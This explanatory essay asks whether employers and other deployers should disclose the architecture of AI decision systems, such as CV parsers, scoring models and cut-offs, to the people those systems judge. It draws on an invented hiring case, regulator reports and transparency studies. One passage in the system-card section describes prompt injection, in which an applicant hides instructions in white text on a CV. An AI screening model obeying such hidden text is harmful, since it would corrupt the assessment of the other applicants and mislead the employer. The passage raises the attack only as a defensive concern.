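# Should deployers disclose the architecture of AI systems to the people affected by them?

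## What an AI decision system is made of and what there is to disclose

Banks, employers, landlords and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a tenancy or a benefit. These systems are usually a chain of components rather than a single program. One piece of software reads the documents, one or more statistical models summarise or score them, and fixed rules act on the scores. A person may look at the result at some point. Whether an organisation should describe this chain to the people it decides about is a separate question from whether it should tell them it uses AI or give them reasons for a particular decision.

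Hiring is a convenient example of such chains because engineers and regulators have both described them in some detail. It is also becoming more automated. In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, cites a survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

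### Models, systems and architecture

A model is one trained statistical component, such as a language model that predicts the next piece of text. A system is everything an organisation builds around it. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, used the term "compound AI system" for a system with several interacting parts, which may include repeated calls to models, search tools and other software. They argued that developers build this way because improving the system is often cheaper than training a better model, and because the surrounding parts give more control, for instance by filtering what a model produces. They reported that 30% of applications built on language models at the data company Databricks used multi-step chains. That figure covers business applications of every sort, so it doesn't show how common chains are in lending or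 hiring.

Not every part of an AI decision system has to be AI. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) sorts the parts into models, which predict, generate or classify; algorithms, which use deterministic logic to route requests and enforce constraints; and tools, such as databases. The designer decides how to arrange the parts and which model and settings to use for each task.

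Those building blocks do not include people, but a description of how an organisation decides about someone must include them. For disclosure, the architecture of a decision system is therefore the order of its steps, the component models and rules that perform them, and the points of human involvement. A point of human involvement is a step at which a person reads, changes, approves or can overturn what the system produces. Component models often come from other companies.

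Engineers also use "architecture" to mean the internal design of a single model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, reports in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that OpenAI declined to publish details of GPT-4's architecture, including its size. A job applicant has no obvious use for those details, but the layout of the whole chain is relevant to her case.

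Layout and settings can matter as much as the choice of model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports tests of four language models as judges of CVs. When comparing two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one significantly more often if it came second, and two picked it less than half the time if it came first. An employer using such a system could truthfully name its model without disclosing the order in which it presented the CVs, even if that order decided an application.

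### Developers, deployers and affected persons

The developer builds or supplies the system, or a model in it. The deployer is the organisation, such as an employer, a bank or a public agency, that uses the system in its own decisions or services. The affected person is whoever the decision is about, whether or not they use the system.

An AI decision system often has more than one developer. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank and traced how information is passed on when a hiring system contains another company's language model. One company supplies the model, another builds it into a screening product, a human resources department uses the product, and applicants receive the outcome. The model's supplier hands over only part of its technical documentation, and Punzi and colleagues argue that the human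 resources department, and in the end the applicants, lack information as a result.

In everyday software, the user is usually also the person affected, as when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe. In a hiring system, the user is the recruiter and the person affected is the applicant. Recruiters typically see a dashboard of scores, sometimes with the candidates' answers. A rejected applicant gets an email, so she doesn't see any confidence level or warning that the developer shows the recruiter.

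*Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on the engineering of machine-learning systems, notes that people who apply for loans, or who face policing and sentencing decisions, may be unable to tell how far humans, hand-written rules or learned models were responsible. People inside the organisation may not know either. The chapter mentions several reports of managers who did not know that a screening tool was discarding many of the applicants for their own vacancies.

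### An invented example: 1,000 applicants for one job

The following case is invented. An employer advertises a job that asks for five years of relevant experience, and 1,000 people apply.

1. A parser, which is a program that extracts information from documents, turns each CV into data fields such as employer, job title, start date and end date.
2. A language model writes a short summary from those fields.
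3. A scoring model compares the summary with the job description and gives a score from 0 to 100.
4. A fixed rule rejects everyone who scores below 70.
5. A recruiter reads the applications that remain and chooses whom to interview.

Suppose that the rule rejects 850 applications and keeps 150. One of the 850 comes from a woman with exactly five years of experience, whose CV has two columns. The parser loses two of those years. Every later step works as its designers intended. The language model summarises her career as three years long, the scoring model gives her 61, and the rule rejects her.

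Real systems look much like this. *MLAR* (2025) describes one in which Google's Gemini model extracts fields from each CV and computes a match score from 0 to 100. The system then emails the top three candidates for each post. Punzi and colleagues set out similar stages: parsing, conversion of the text into numerical form, scoring, shortlisting and a final decision by a person. The ICO warns jobseekers that an employer may reject an application before any recruiter can review it if its score falls below a set threshold.

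The lost years are realistic too. In *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a CV parser they built for the Chinese company Alibaba. They found that about 20% of CVs have multi-column layouts that break the normal reading order. They tested parsers on 100 real CVs using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a parser misses fields or fills them wrongly. On employment and education dates, a widely used commercial parser scored 0.879 and their own scored 0.984. Better parsers make such mistakes rarer, but with several dates on every CV, a pool of 1,000 would probably still contain some wrong or missing dates.

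An error over dates does so much damage because it comes first. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment AI, that early errors limit what later stages can recover. Even a perfect ranking model cannot rank a qualified candidate who never reaches it. They also warn against treating missing information as negative. The hypothetical parser did not mark the two years as unknown, so every later stage treated three years of experience as fact. Older screening software could be harsher. HR Brew's *Is your AI application tracking system rejecting talented candidates?* (2021) covered a Harvard Business School report on programs that rejected people outright for gaps in their employment history.

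### "A human reviews applications"

Suppose the employer writes on its careers page, "A human reviews applications." This is true for the 150 people above the cut-off but false for the woman with the missing years, because her application never reached a person. The employer need not be lying, since whoever wrote the sentence may have been thinking of the recruiter, who does spend days reading applications.

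The ICO found the same split in practice. Its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that many rejections involved no real human judgement. In one case study, in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject the candidates. The employers volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings show that the pattern exists but not how common it is across the economy.

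The ICO does not accept that people were involved in an employer's decision just because they chose the number 70 and configured the scoring model. It reasons that design happens long before anyone applies and so cannot alter the outcome for a specific person.

The regulator is less strict about some fixed rules. Many employers start with a yes-or-no "kill question", such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK. In *Key findings*, another chapter of the same report, the ICO takes the view that such a filter enforces a static condition without evaluating anybody, and so involves no "decision" in the sense of data protection law. The cut-off at 70 is also a fixed rule, but it acts on a number from a model's assessment of the person, so a description of the rule alone would leave out most of what happened to her.

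### Three kinds of information she could receive

A notice of AI use states that AI is or was used, but not how the system is built. The applicant would receive a line in the job advertisement or the confirmation email saying "We use AI tools to help assess applications." All 1,000 applicants would get the same line, and she would learn nothing from it about a parser or a cut-off.

An architecture disclosure describes the system's steps, its component models and the points where humans are involved. A job applicant, for example, would learn that software extracts data from her CV, a language model from a named supplier summarises the data, another model scores the summary, and a recruiter reads only applications scoring 70 or more. Every applicant would receive the same text, and it would not include her score or the data extracted from her CV.

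An explanation of the decision gives the reasons for one applicant's result. She would learn that she scored 61, mainly because the system had recorded three years of relevant experience and the job required five. She would see at once that the three-year figure was wrong, though she might not know that a parser had made the mistake.

That is a good explanation. A poor one ("other candidates were a closer match") would leave her knowing no more than before. The other two kinds of information can also be given well or badly, and having one kind does not supply the others.

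Policy documents do not always distinguish between the process a system follows and the factors behind a particular result. In *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, asks that people know when they are interacting with AI and that those harmed by a system be able to challenge its output. It also asks for plain information on the data, "factors, processes and/or logic" behind a result. This request groups factors with processes, but an employer could describe its process to all 1,000 applicants without telling any of them the factors in their own case.

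Candidates at the employers in the ICO report generally knew about the tools, since these were an obvious part of applying. Beyond that, they often received only general remarks, a reference to another company's privacy policy, or both.

### The choices any disclosure rule must make

A government or company that writes a disclosure rule has to decide what the deployer must disclose, to whom, when, and in how much detail. Legislators in Europe, Colorado and California have answered these questions differently.

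The *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021), a template for British public bodies, shows what a deployer might disclose. It had separate fields for the outside supplier and its role, the type of model, how the tool fits into the wider decision process, the information it gives the human decision-maker, the decisions that people take, and the routes for appeal. It marked the supplier, model type, human decisions and appeals as required, but not a link to documents on the system architecture. A public body could therefore complete the required fields without setting out the order of the steps. Because this is an early version, it is better evidence of priorities at the time than of current practice.

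The audience for a disclosure might be the affected person alone, all applicants, the general public, or a regulator in confidence. A deployer can serve several audiences at once. The current *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), which the government last updated in May 2025, has one tier in simple language for the public and a longer one for specialists such as journalists and academic researchers. It instructs public bodies to complete every section. The NTIA likewise favours disclosure at several levels of detail, because affected people, users, experts and regulators need different things, and it accepts that some material should go only to trusted recipients.

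The employer can give notice and describe the architecture before or after the decision, but it can explain the outcome only afterward. Disclosure on request spares the employer from writing to 850 people who may not care, but it reaches only those who think to ask, and an applicant may have no reason to suspect that a parser was involved.

Detail is the hardest of the four to fix in a rule. A disclosure can be as brief as "automated tools", or it can give the supplier and version of every component model, the exact cut-off and the parser's error rate on two-column CVs. The OECD thinks disclosure should be in proportion to the importance of the interaction, and should not in general extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. That still leaves a wide range, and a few words can change what an applicant believes. For example,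 a deployer could describe the same system as "A human reviews applications" or as "A recruiter reads applications that score 70 or above, and nobody reads the rest".

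## What knowing the architecture could do for an affected person

Suppose the employer now sends the rejected applicant an accurate description of the system's architecture. She learns the steps and the cut-off, but not her own score or how many years of experience the parser recorded. There are several reasons to think the description would still help her, but some are weaker than others in her case.

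### What she gains from the description alone

The description shows her where mistakes could have happened. Until now she may have attributed the rejection to a recruiter's low opinion of her career, which is hard to argue with. Once she knows software extracted her work history before any assessment began, she can ask the employer to check the extraction. But she has no evidence of a mistake, and the same description went to the other 849 people the rule rejected. If they all ask for a check, the employer will have to go through hundreds of correctly read CVs to find a few misread ones.

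Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, offer a way to judge whether such information is good enough. For a decision to count as contestable, they require only evidence of a serious possibility of error, which should be enough to start a review, rather than evidence that would overturn the decision. Telling an applicant "we use a parser" probably falls short of this standard, but adding that the parser "often loses dates from CVs with two columns" might meet it if she remembers that hers had two columns.

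A description of the chain can also show who is responsible for what. One company may have built the parser and another the language model, while the employer picked 70 as the cut-off. The applicant hardly needs to know this for a single complaint, because the employer chose the parts and can run her application again. The name of the parser's supplier matters more for her next application, because if another employer uses the same parser, it may drop the same two years from her CV.

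Learning that a recruiter took part in a decision would not by itself show that the recruiter was responsible for it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a person who decides on the basis of a system's recommendation is responsible for the decision only if she has an explanation of the recommendation. On this view, a recruiter who saw only the number 61 would not be responsible for a decision based on it.

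Another argument is that the employer owes the applicant an explanation even if it does not help her change anything. *Challenging the Machine*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, notes that the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution often requires the government to tell people why it is making a decision and to let them challenge it. The clause does not bind private employers, so the argument that they owe an explanation has to be a moral one.

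Huang and Grote trace an influential moral version of the right to explanation to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who bases it on "informed self-advocacy", roughly a person's ability to speak up for herself with the relevant facts. They list Grant, Behrends and Basl, in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2025), among the critics who think this interest cannot support the right by itself and look for something more basic. Huang and Grote also cite that paper for the point that an unreliable model will almost inevitably fail to be fair or legitimate.

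If so, the employer has a duty to the applicant before it discloses anything. An employer whose parser drops years from people's work histories should fix the parser, and clearly describing a careless process shows the applicant little respect. Huang and Grote would reply that these are separate obligations. Experts have to show that a model is fit to use on everyone, while an individual needs information about her own result, since even a reliable system will get some people wrong. An architecture disclosure meets neither obligation very well. It does not prove that the system works, and if 1,000 people receive the same text, it tells each of them little about their own result.

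A stronger argument is that knowing the architecture can correct false beliefs. An applicant who has read "A human reviews applications" will think that a person considered her career and preferred others. She has no reason to look for a data error or ask for human review, because she believes she has already had it. A notice of AI use would not correct her belief, since she could suppose that the AI merely helped the recruiter. An explanation such as "You scored 61 because we recorded three years of experience" would not correct it either, since a recruiter could still have read her whole CV. Only a fact about the architecture would correct it, namely that nobody reads applications that score below 70.

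### Which complaint each part supports

The table goes through the invented chain and pairs each fact with the complaint it would let the applicant make.

| Part of the chain | What the employer discloses | Complaint she could make | What she would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Work history comes from the CV and from earlier applications | The data are wrong, out of date or about someone else | The data held on her |
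| Parser | Software turns the CV into data fields, and nobody checks them | The fields do not match the CV | The extracted fields |
| Summarising model | A language model writes the summary that gets the score | The summary leaves out or distorts something important | The summary |
| Scoring model | A model compares the summary with the job description | The score depends on something irrelevant or unlawful | Her score, the factors behind it and often data on other applicants |
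| Cut-off | A rule rejects every score below 70 | The line is too high, or the employer should have made an exception | Her score and the reason for choosing 70 |
| Human reviewer | A recruiter reads only applications at 70 or above | No person considered her application | Her score, or confirmation that she fell below the line |

Complaints about data are the easiest to win. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) lists errors that can get into a loan application: an out-of-date employment status, duplicate entries in a credit history, and court records that belong to another person of the same name. According to the paper, people rarely notice these errors because they usually know only the data they entered themselves.

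Their argument for reversing such decisions doesn't require the applicant to know anything about how the model works. The employer recorded three years of experience for her, but she has five. Suppose the model gives her 61 based on the recorded figure, which is below the cut-off, and would give her 74 based on the true one, which is above it. If she can prove the true figure, and if the model judges correctly when it has the right data, then the decision was wrong by the employer's own standards. The employer could avoid that conclusion only by denying that its model judges correctly, which would also cast doubt on its decisions about the other 999 applicants.

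She would have to show much more to support a complaint about the scoring model. Huang and Grote discuss the case of Kyle Behm, an applicant for low-skilled service jobs who had bipolar disorder. A lawsuit alleged that the screening algorithm used personality tests unrelated to the work and led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions. A description of the chain could have revealed that the screening included a personality test. Behm would still have had to show that his result kept him from getting the interview, that his illness explained the result, and that the illness did not matter for the job. He had reports from earlier employers to support the last point, but Huang and Grote observe that another candidate with the same test result might have had no such evidence.

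Developers can often train many models that perform equally well overall but give different results for particular people, such as applicants who score near the cut-off. Freiesleben and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity. If 40 of 100 equally good scoring models would pass an applicant and 60 would reject her, at least 40 of them are wrong, whichever answer is correct. So if the employer's data on her are accurate and it has no good reason to prefer the model it used, the chance that it misjudged her is at least 40%. Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to report this figure to the person concerned. It would give her a strong reason to ask a recruiter to look again, but it differs between applicants, so a general description of the system could not include it.

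The cut-off is a policy choice. By setting it at 70, the employer accepted that some good candidates would score lower, and an applicant who objects to the cut-off is arguing that the employer accepted too many such mistakes. Her complaint may be fair, but it does little to show that the employer misjudged her in particular.

Huang and Grote limit most of their analysis to fully automated decisions because human involvement complicates a challenge. A recruiter may misuse a sound score or make up for a bad one. Any of the 150 applicants who reached the recruiter but didn't get an interview would need to know how the recruiter used the score, whereas the woman with the missing years needs to know only that her application never reached the recruiter.

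### The case for giving reasons instead

The strongest contrary view is that a rejected person needs reasons, not a system diagram. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) did the most to turn this view into a practical proposal, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They argued that an explanation could help someone understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time, all without explaining the system's internal logic. A modern model may contain millions of interacting variables, and a description of them would be useless to almost everyone.

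"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations that state which facts led to a result and how different facts would have changed it, if everything else had stayed the same. In its example, a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because her income is £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if her income were £45,000. Software usually finds the alternative values by trying changes to the inputs until a small one flips the result. The software has to run the model many times but doesn't need to look inside it, so the method is inexpensive and protects most trade secrets.

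A counterfactual explanation for the job applicant might read:

> Your application scored 61. With two more years of relevant experience, it would have scored 74 and a recruiter would have read it.

This is short and true, but badly misleading. The applicant has five years of experience, and the advertisement asked for five. She will conclude that the employer secretly wanted seven, or that it considered two of her years irrelevant. She probably won't guess that the employer believes she has three. She may even spend two years gaining experience she didn't need.

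Huang and Grote's distinction between recourse and contesting explains what has gone wrong. Recourse is advice on how to get a better decision in future, and it assumes that the last one was sound. Someone who contests a decision suspects that it was unsound. The sentence above is good advice for an applicant who really has three years of experience.

Wachter and colleagues could fairly answer that this is a poor specimen of their method. Their general form states the current values as well as the alternative ones, so the employer should have written:

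> Your application scored 61 because we recorded three years of relevant experience. If we had recorded five, it would have scored 74.

A counterfactual can help a person find a mistake in her data. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about her, and the counterfactual directs her to the few that mattered. Proponents of counterfactuals had such cases in mind when they described them as a guide for checking one's data.

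Even the better version helps her only if the employer picks the right variable, because several counterfactuals are usually true at once. A professional certificate might also have raised her score above 70, and if the employer sends her that counterfactual, she won't see the number three. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find data errors. They also warn that a decision-maker may choose the one that suits it, which other philosophers have called "explanation hacking".

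Freiesleben and colleagues also identify a logical gap. Suppose the applicant learns that someone almost identical to her, with one more month of experience, would have passed. If two such similar people ought to get the same decision, at least one of the results is wrong. But the wrong result may be the other person's, in which case the employer should reject both. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such explanations, even combined with sound intuitions about who resembles whom, establish only that there is an error somewhere among the decisions for the applicant and people similar to her.

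The explanation also depends on which part of the chain the search covers. If the software varies only the data that reach the scoring model, it can find an explanation based on years or certificates. If it starts from the file the applicant uploaded and varies the layout too, it could find that "if your CV had had one column, it would have scored 74." That would lead her to the parser. But nobody would think to vary the layout without knowing that the chain began with a parser, so the employer needs to understand its own architecture to produce the most useful explanation.

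Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that decision-makers show people the personal information used in the decision and let them query the model with other values. Huang and Grote propose something similar but would limit the number of tries. The applicant would open a page with the extracted fields, change three years to five and see the score go from 61 to 74. This would help her far more than a description of the system.

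The description would still be worth having as a second document. The fields and the score would not tell her whether a recruiter had ever seen her application, or why the two years had vanished, which affects what she should do. The parser will probably lose them again if the employer reruns the original CV, but it might read a one-column CV correctly. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals may not be enough where people need to understand how a system functions, and that they do not provide the statistics needed to test it for bias. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) likewise treats recourse as only one part of contesting a decision, and one that often omits transparency about the process.

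### Who has to do the work

Every form of disclosure discussed so far relies on the applicant to act on it. Edwards and Veale (2017) argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that this is a mistake, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation. They compare a right to explanation with consent to online privacy policies, which is meant to give people control over their data but in practice means ticking a box under a text that few of them read. A law that relies on individuals to use explanations, they claim, creates a "transparency fallacy".

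Edwards and Veale add that explanations may work worst for the people most likely to ask for them. A simplified account of a complex model captures its main patterns and leaves out unusual cases. Someone who finds a decision bizarre is probably more likely than average to be an unusual case. Edwards and Veale admit that nobody had tested this. The point also applies more to explanations of models than to a plain list of steps.

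Edwards and Veale's broader objection applies to both. Suppose the applicant finds her missing years, complains and gets her interview. The parser will still misread other CVs. If a fifth of the 1,000 applicants used multi-column layouts, the share that Zhu and colleagues found, about 200 ran the same risk, and most of them will never know. Edwards and Veale would put more effort into building better systems from the start, and into giving regulators and civil society groups the power to review a system as a whole.

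Kaminski and Urban (2021) give the best reply in *The Right to Contest AI*. American proposals at the time concentrated on the kind of system-wide oversight that Edwards and Veale favour, and Kaminski and Urban argue for adding an individual right to contest, modelled on due process. They classify possible rights by whether legislators spell out the details in advance or leave a general standard for others to interpret, and by whether the law concentrates on procedure or gives people substantive rights. For example, a fixed deadline for the employer's answer would be a procedural rule, while a right to a decision based on accurate data would be substantive.

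Such a right would reduce how much the applicant has to know. If the employer must investigate once she complains, she does not have to find the faulty component herself. She needs only enough information to suspect an error and to know where to write. A short description of the chain might well be enough for that, though it would never be enough to prove her case.

However, individual appeals can make a system less accurate overall, as *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, an essay in Psyche, points out. If most appeals against exam grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved low marks, and human reviewers give in to some of them, more grades will be wrong. Appeals from confident job applicants with weak CVs could have the same effect on hiring. The essay therefore recommends a right to an appeal that examines how well the whole tool performs.

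*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes a right for affected groups to contest AI systems together. An architecture disclosure helps here because it is the same for everyone. Two hundred people with similar CVs could not easily pool their personal explanations, since each concerns a different career, but they could all point to the same CV parser.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal and question the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to understand and govern it. As Edwards and Veale summarise them, people may work hard to find and interpret information about a system, only to discover that they have little power to change anything. The applicant might learn that nobody read her CV, write to the employer, and be told that all decisions are final.

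This is a serious objection to disclosure by itself, and Kaminski and Urban's right to contest is the natural answer because it gives people the missing power. But people also need information to use that power. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) gives the example of teachers in Houston who lost their contracts after algorithmic decisions, and argues that people in their position get too little information about how the decision was made and how to challenge it. An employer that describes its system could meet the second need by adding one line on where to send a complaint and who will read it.

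### Whether this asks more of AI than of people

Employers rejected people without explanation long before they used software. A recruiter in 1990 might have thrown out half the applications to finish work early, without telling any applicant how she had decided. Huang and Grote cite *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) for the worry that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a higher standard than people. When a person makes a decision, we usually accept the reasons she gives and don't demand an account of what happened in her brain. On this view, we should accept the same kind of explanation from a machine.

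According to a summary by the research group MINT, Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

One reply is that a recruiter who tells a candidate that experience counted most will often feel bound to treat the next candidate the same way, whereas a program that generates explanations does not constrain the model it describes. The comparison with brains is also a good argument against requiring employers to explain the inner workings of the scoring model, but a weaker one against requiring them to tell an applicant whether anyone opened her CV. Applicants could have asked that before employers used AI, and employers can answer it without explaining how the model works. Consistency would then require employers to be equally open about human processes. If an intern sorts the applications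 by university before the recruiter sees them, applicants have as much reason to know that as to know that a parser processed their CVs.

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is sceptical for another reason. The explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, so Taylor argues that it would be better to judge those systems by their outcomes. This approach has much to recommend it in the invented case. An employer that compared pass rates for one-column and two-column CVs would probably find the fault in its parser sooner than any applicant could, and it would protect people who never thought to complain. But this applicant would not get her interview unless the employer also reviewed the applications it had already rejected.

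## How the deployer learns what is in its own system

An employer can describe its screening system only as well as it understands the system, and it may have built very little of it. Suppose the employer in the example bought its chain as a single product from a recruitment software company. This vendor built the scoring model, licensed the parser from another firm, and pays an AI laboratory each time the product calls a language model. The employer supplied the job description and chose 70 as the cut-off. Its only contract is with the vendor, so it can learn about the parser and the language model only from the vendor or from what the developers of those components publish.

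Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that arrangements like this, in which several organisations pass data to one another and jointly produce an outcome, are increasingly normal. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far along the chain any one organisation can see. The employer can see the vendor and perhaps the vendor's direct suppliers, but probably not those suppliers' own suppliers. The parser's developer has similar trouble seeing how its output is used further along the chain. If it doesn't know that the output feeds an automatic rejection, it has little reason to warn anyone about two-column CVs.

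### Model cards and system cards

The standard document for a component model is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short record that accompanies a trained model. The developer uses it to state who built the model, what it is for and which uses fall outside that purpose. The developer also describes the training and test data and reports how well the model performed, with separate results for different groups of people and different conditions.

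Those separate results could have helped the rejected applicant. A single average would have hidden the fault that removed two years from her record, but if the parser's developer had reported its accuracy on dates separately for one-column and two-column CVs, the vendor would have known to look for it.

A model card covers one model. A system card covers more, but how much more depends on who wrote it. In 2023 Meta published 22 system cards for ordinary users of Facebook and Instagram. Each card explains in plain language how one ranking system, such as the one behind the Instagram feed, gathers posts, which signals it uses to predict what someone will want to see, and how the user can change the result. These cards come close to disclosing architecture, although they cover what people see on their phones rather than decisions such as who gets a job.

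AI laboratories also use the name "system card" for a very different document, a long technical report on what a new model can do, what harm it might cause and which safeguards surround it. The "system" is roughly the model plus those safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

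Anthropic released the successors to both in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the new card roughly chapter by chapter. It starts with training, then covers tests for dangerous abilities, including biological threats, and an outside evaluator's report. Later chapters cover cybersecurity, safeguards and the model's safety when it acts as an agent.

Suppose the vendor's summaries come from Fable 5.2 and the rejected applicant gets hold of this card. She could learn who developed the model, something about its training, and how it performed in safety tests. The card also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. A job applicant could do this with white text on a CV, so the vendor has good reason to read that part.

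But she couldn't learn from the card why she was rejected. Anthropic wrote it without knowing what prompt the vendor would use, that a parser would supply three years of experience instead of five, or that another company's model would turn the summary into a score of 61. She also couldn't learn from it that there was a cut-off, that nobody reads applications below it, or even that her application had gone to Claude. She would depend on the employer to tell her Claude was used, and the employer would depend on the vendor.

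### Why documents about the parts do not describe the whole

An unusually helpful vendor might give the employer an accurate document for each of its three models. Those documents would still omit much of what determines an applicant's result, because the vendor and the employer added it later.

The vendor wrote the prompt for the language model. The prompts "Summarise this person's relevant experience" and "List any weaknesses in this application" would produce quite different summaries of the same career. The vendor also decided whether to send every CV to the same model or short ones to a cheaper model, a choice engineers call routing. The employer added the job description and the cut-off. The tests in *Can AI Judge You?* showed that the order in which software presents two CVs to a model can change which one wins. No developer of a general-purpose model could state that order in advance.

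Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. They say that an agent's safety-relevant behaviour comes from its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model, and warn that documents that cover only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers.

Accuracy figures have to be combined too, and the result can be surprising. Suppose that the parser, the summarising model and the scoring model each handle 98% of cases correctly, and that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The share of applications that pass through all three without an error is

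0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.941

or about 94%. Of 1,000 applicants, about 59 would suffer at least one error. The developers could truthfully print "98% accurate" on all three documents, and the employer would find 94% on none of them.

Errors in real systems are unlikely to be independent. The share of applications processed without error could be anywhere from 94%, if each step failed on a different 20 CVs, to 98%, if every step failed on the same 20. The errors could also fall very unevenly across applicants. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants used multi-column layouts and all 20 of the parser's errors fell on them. Their chance of a parsing error would be 10%, and everyone else's would be zero.

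The calculation doesn't show how many *decisions* are wrong. An error that lowers a score from 91 to 88 doesn't change the decision, since both scores are above the cut-off. Developers can also miss faults when they measure each step separately. The language model in the example correctly summarised a career that the parser had wrongly recorded, so it would pass a test of summaries alone. Catching the fault requires testing the whole chain, from the uploaded file to the rejection, which only the vendor or the employer can do.

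### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured what companies disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, partly with an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

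The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group with an average of 36. Some of the indicators concern facts that a vendor or an employer would want before relying on a model:

| Fact about the model | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes | 13 |
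| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Which other models it derives from | 7 |
| How the developer numbers and retires versions | At most 7 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| How far the training data overlap with the test data | 0 |

The last row affects how far the capability results can be trusted. A model that has already seen the test questions may do better on the test than on real CVs, and no customer can tell how much better.

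Wan and colleagues also found that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and components. Many of these companies publish a model card or a technical report, so the existence of a card is weak evidence that it contains what a deployer needs.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Some disclosure did decline, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The index is also becoming dated, since the models it scored, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, were flagship products in May 2025.

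The three companies with the highest transparency scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This suggests that such transparency is appropriate for firms that sell to businesses, although one company that declined to take part told the researchers it was not. Selling to businesses can still limit what developers know. IBM and Writer disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how heavily people use their models and for what, so the accountability horizon affects developers too.

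Staufer and colleagues studied products one step further down the chain, looking for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents. They used only public information up to the end of 2025 and corrections from the companies, four of which offered substantive comments. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%, and nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, or 56%. Agents for business workflows, the group closest to a hiring product, had the highest share of these 240 entries empty, at 66%.

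Nearly all of the 30 agents relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a buyer could often guess roughly which model was inside. But only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than just for the underlying model.

Both studies measure public disclosure, and a vendor may tell a paying customer more in confidence. The agent index also left out products for a single field, so it did not cover dedicated hiring tools, but one of its case studies resembles the employer's position. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build their own agents by filling in templates, and it selects one of OpenAI's models automatically. HubSpot had commissioned security tests but published neither the methods nor the results. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither the platform nor the business using it can fully see what the other has contributed.

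### Inventories of components

Software companies can already learn some of what is inside a product from a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components with their suppliers and versions. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, customers can search their lists instead of writing to every supplier. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, now have fields for both.

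The employer's inventory would list the parser, the language model and the scoring model, and the version of each. If a researcher later showed that version 4 of the parser drops dates from two-column CVs, every employer with version 4 in its inventory could check its past rejections.

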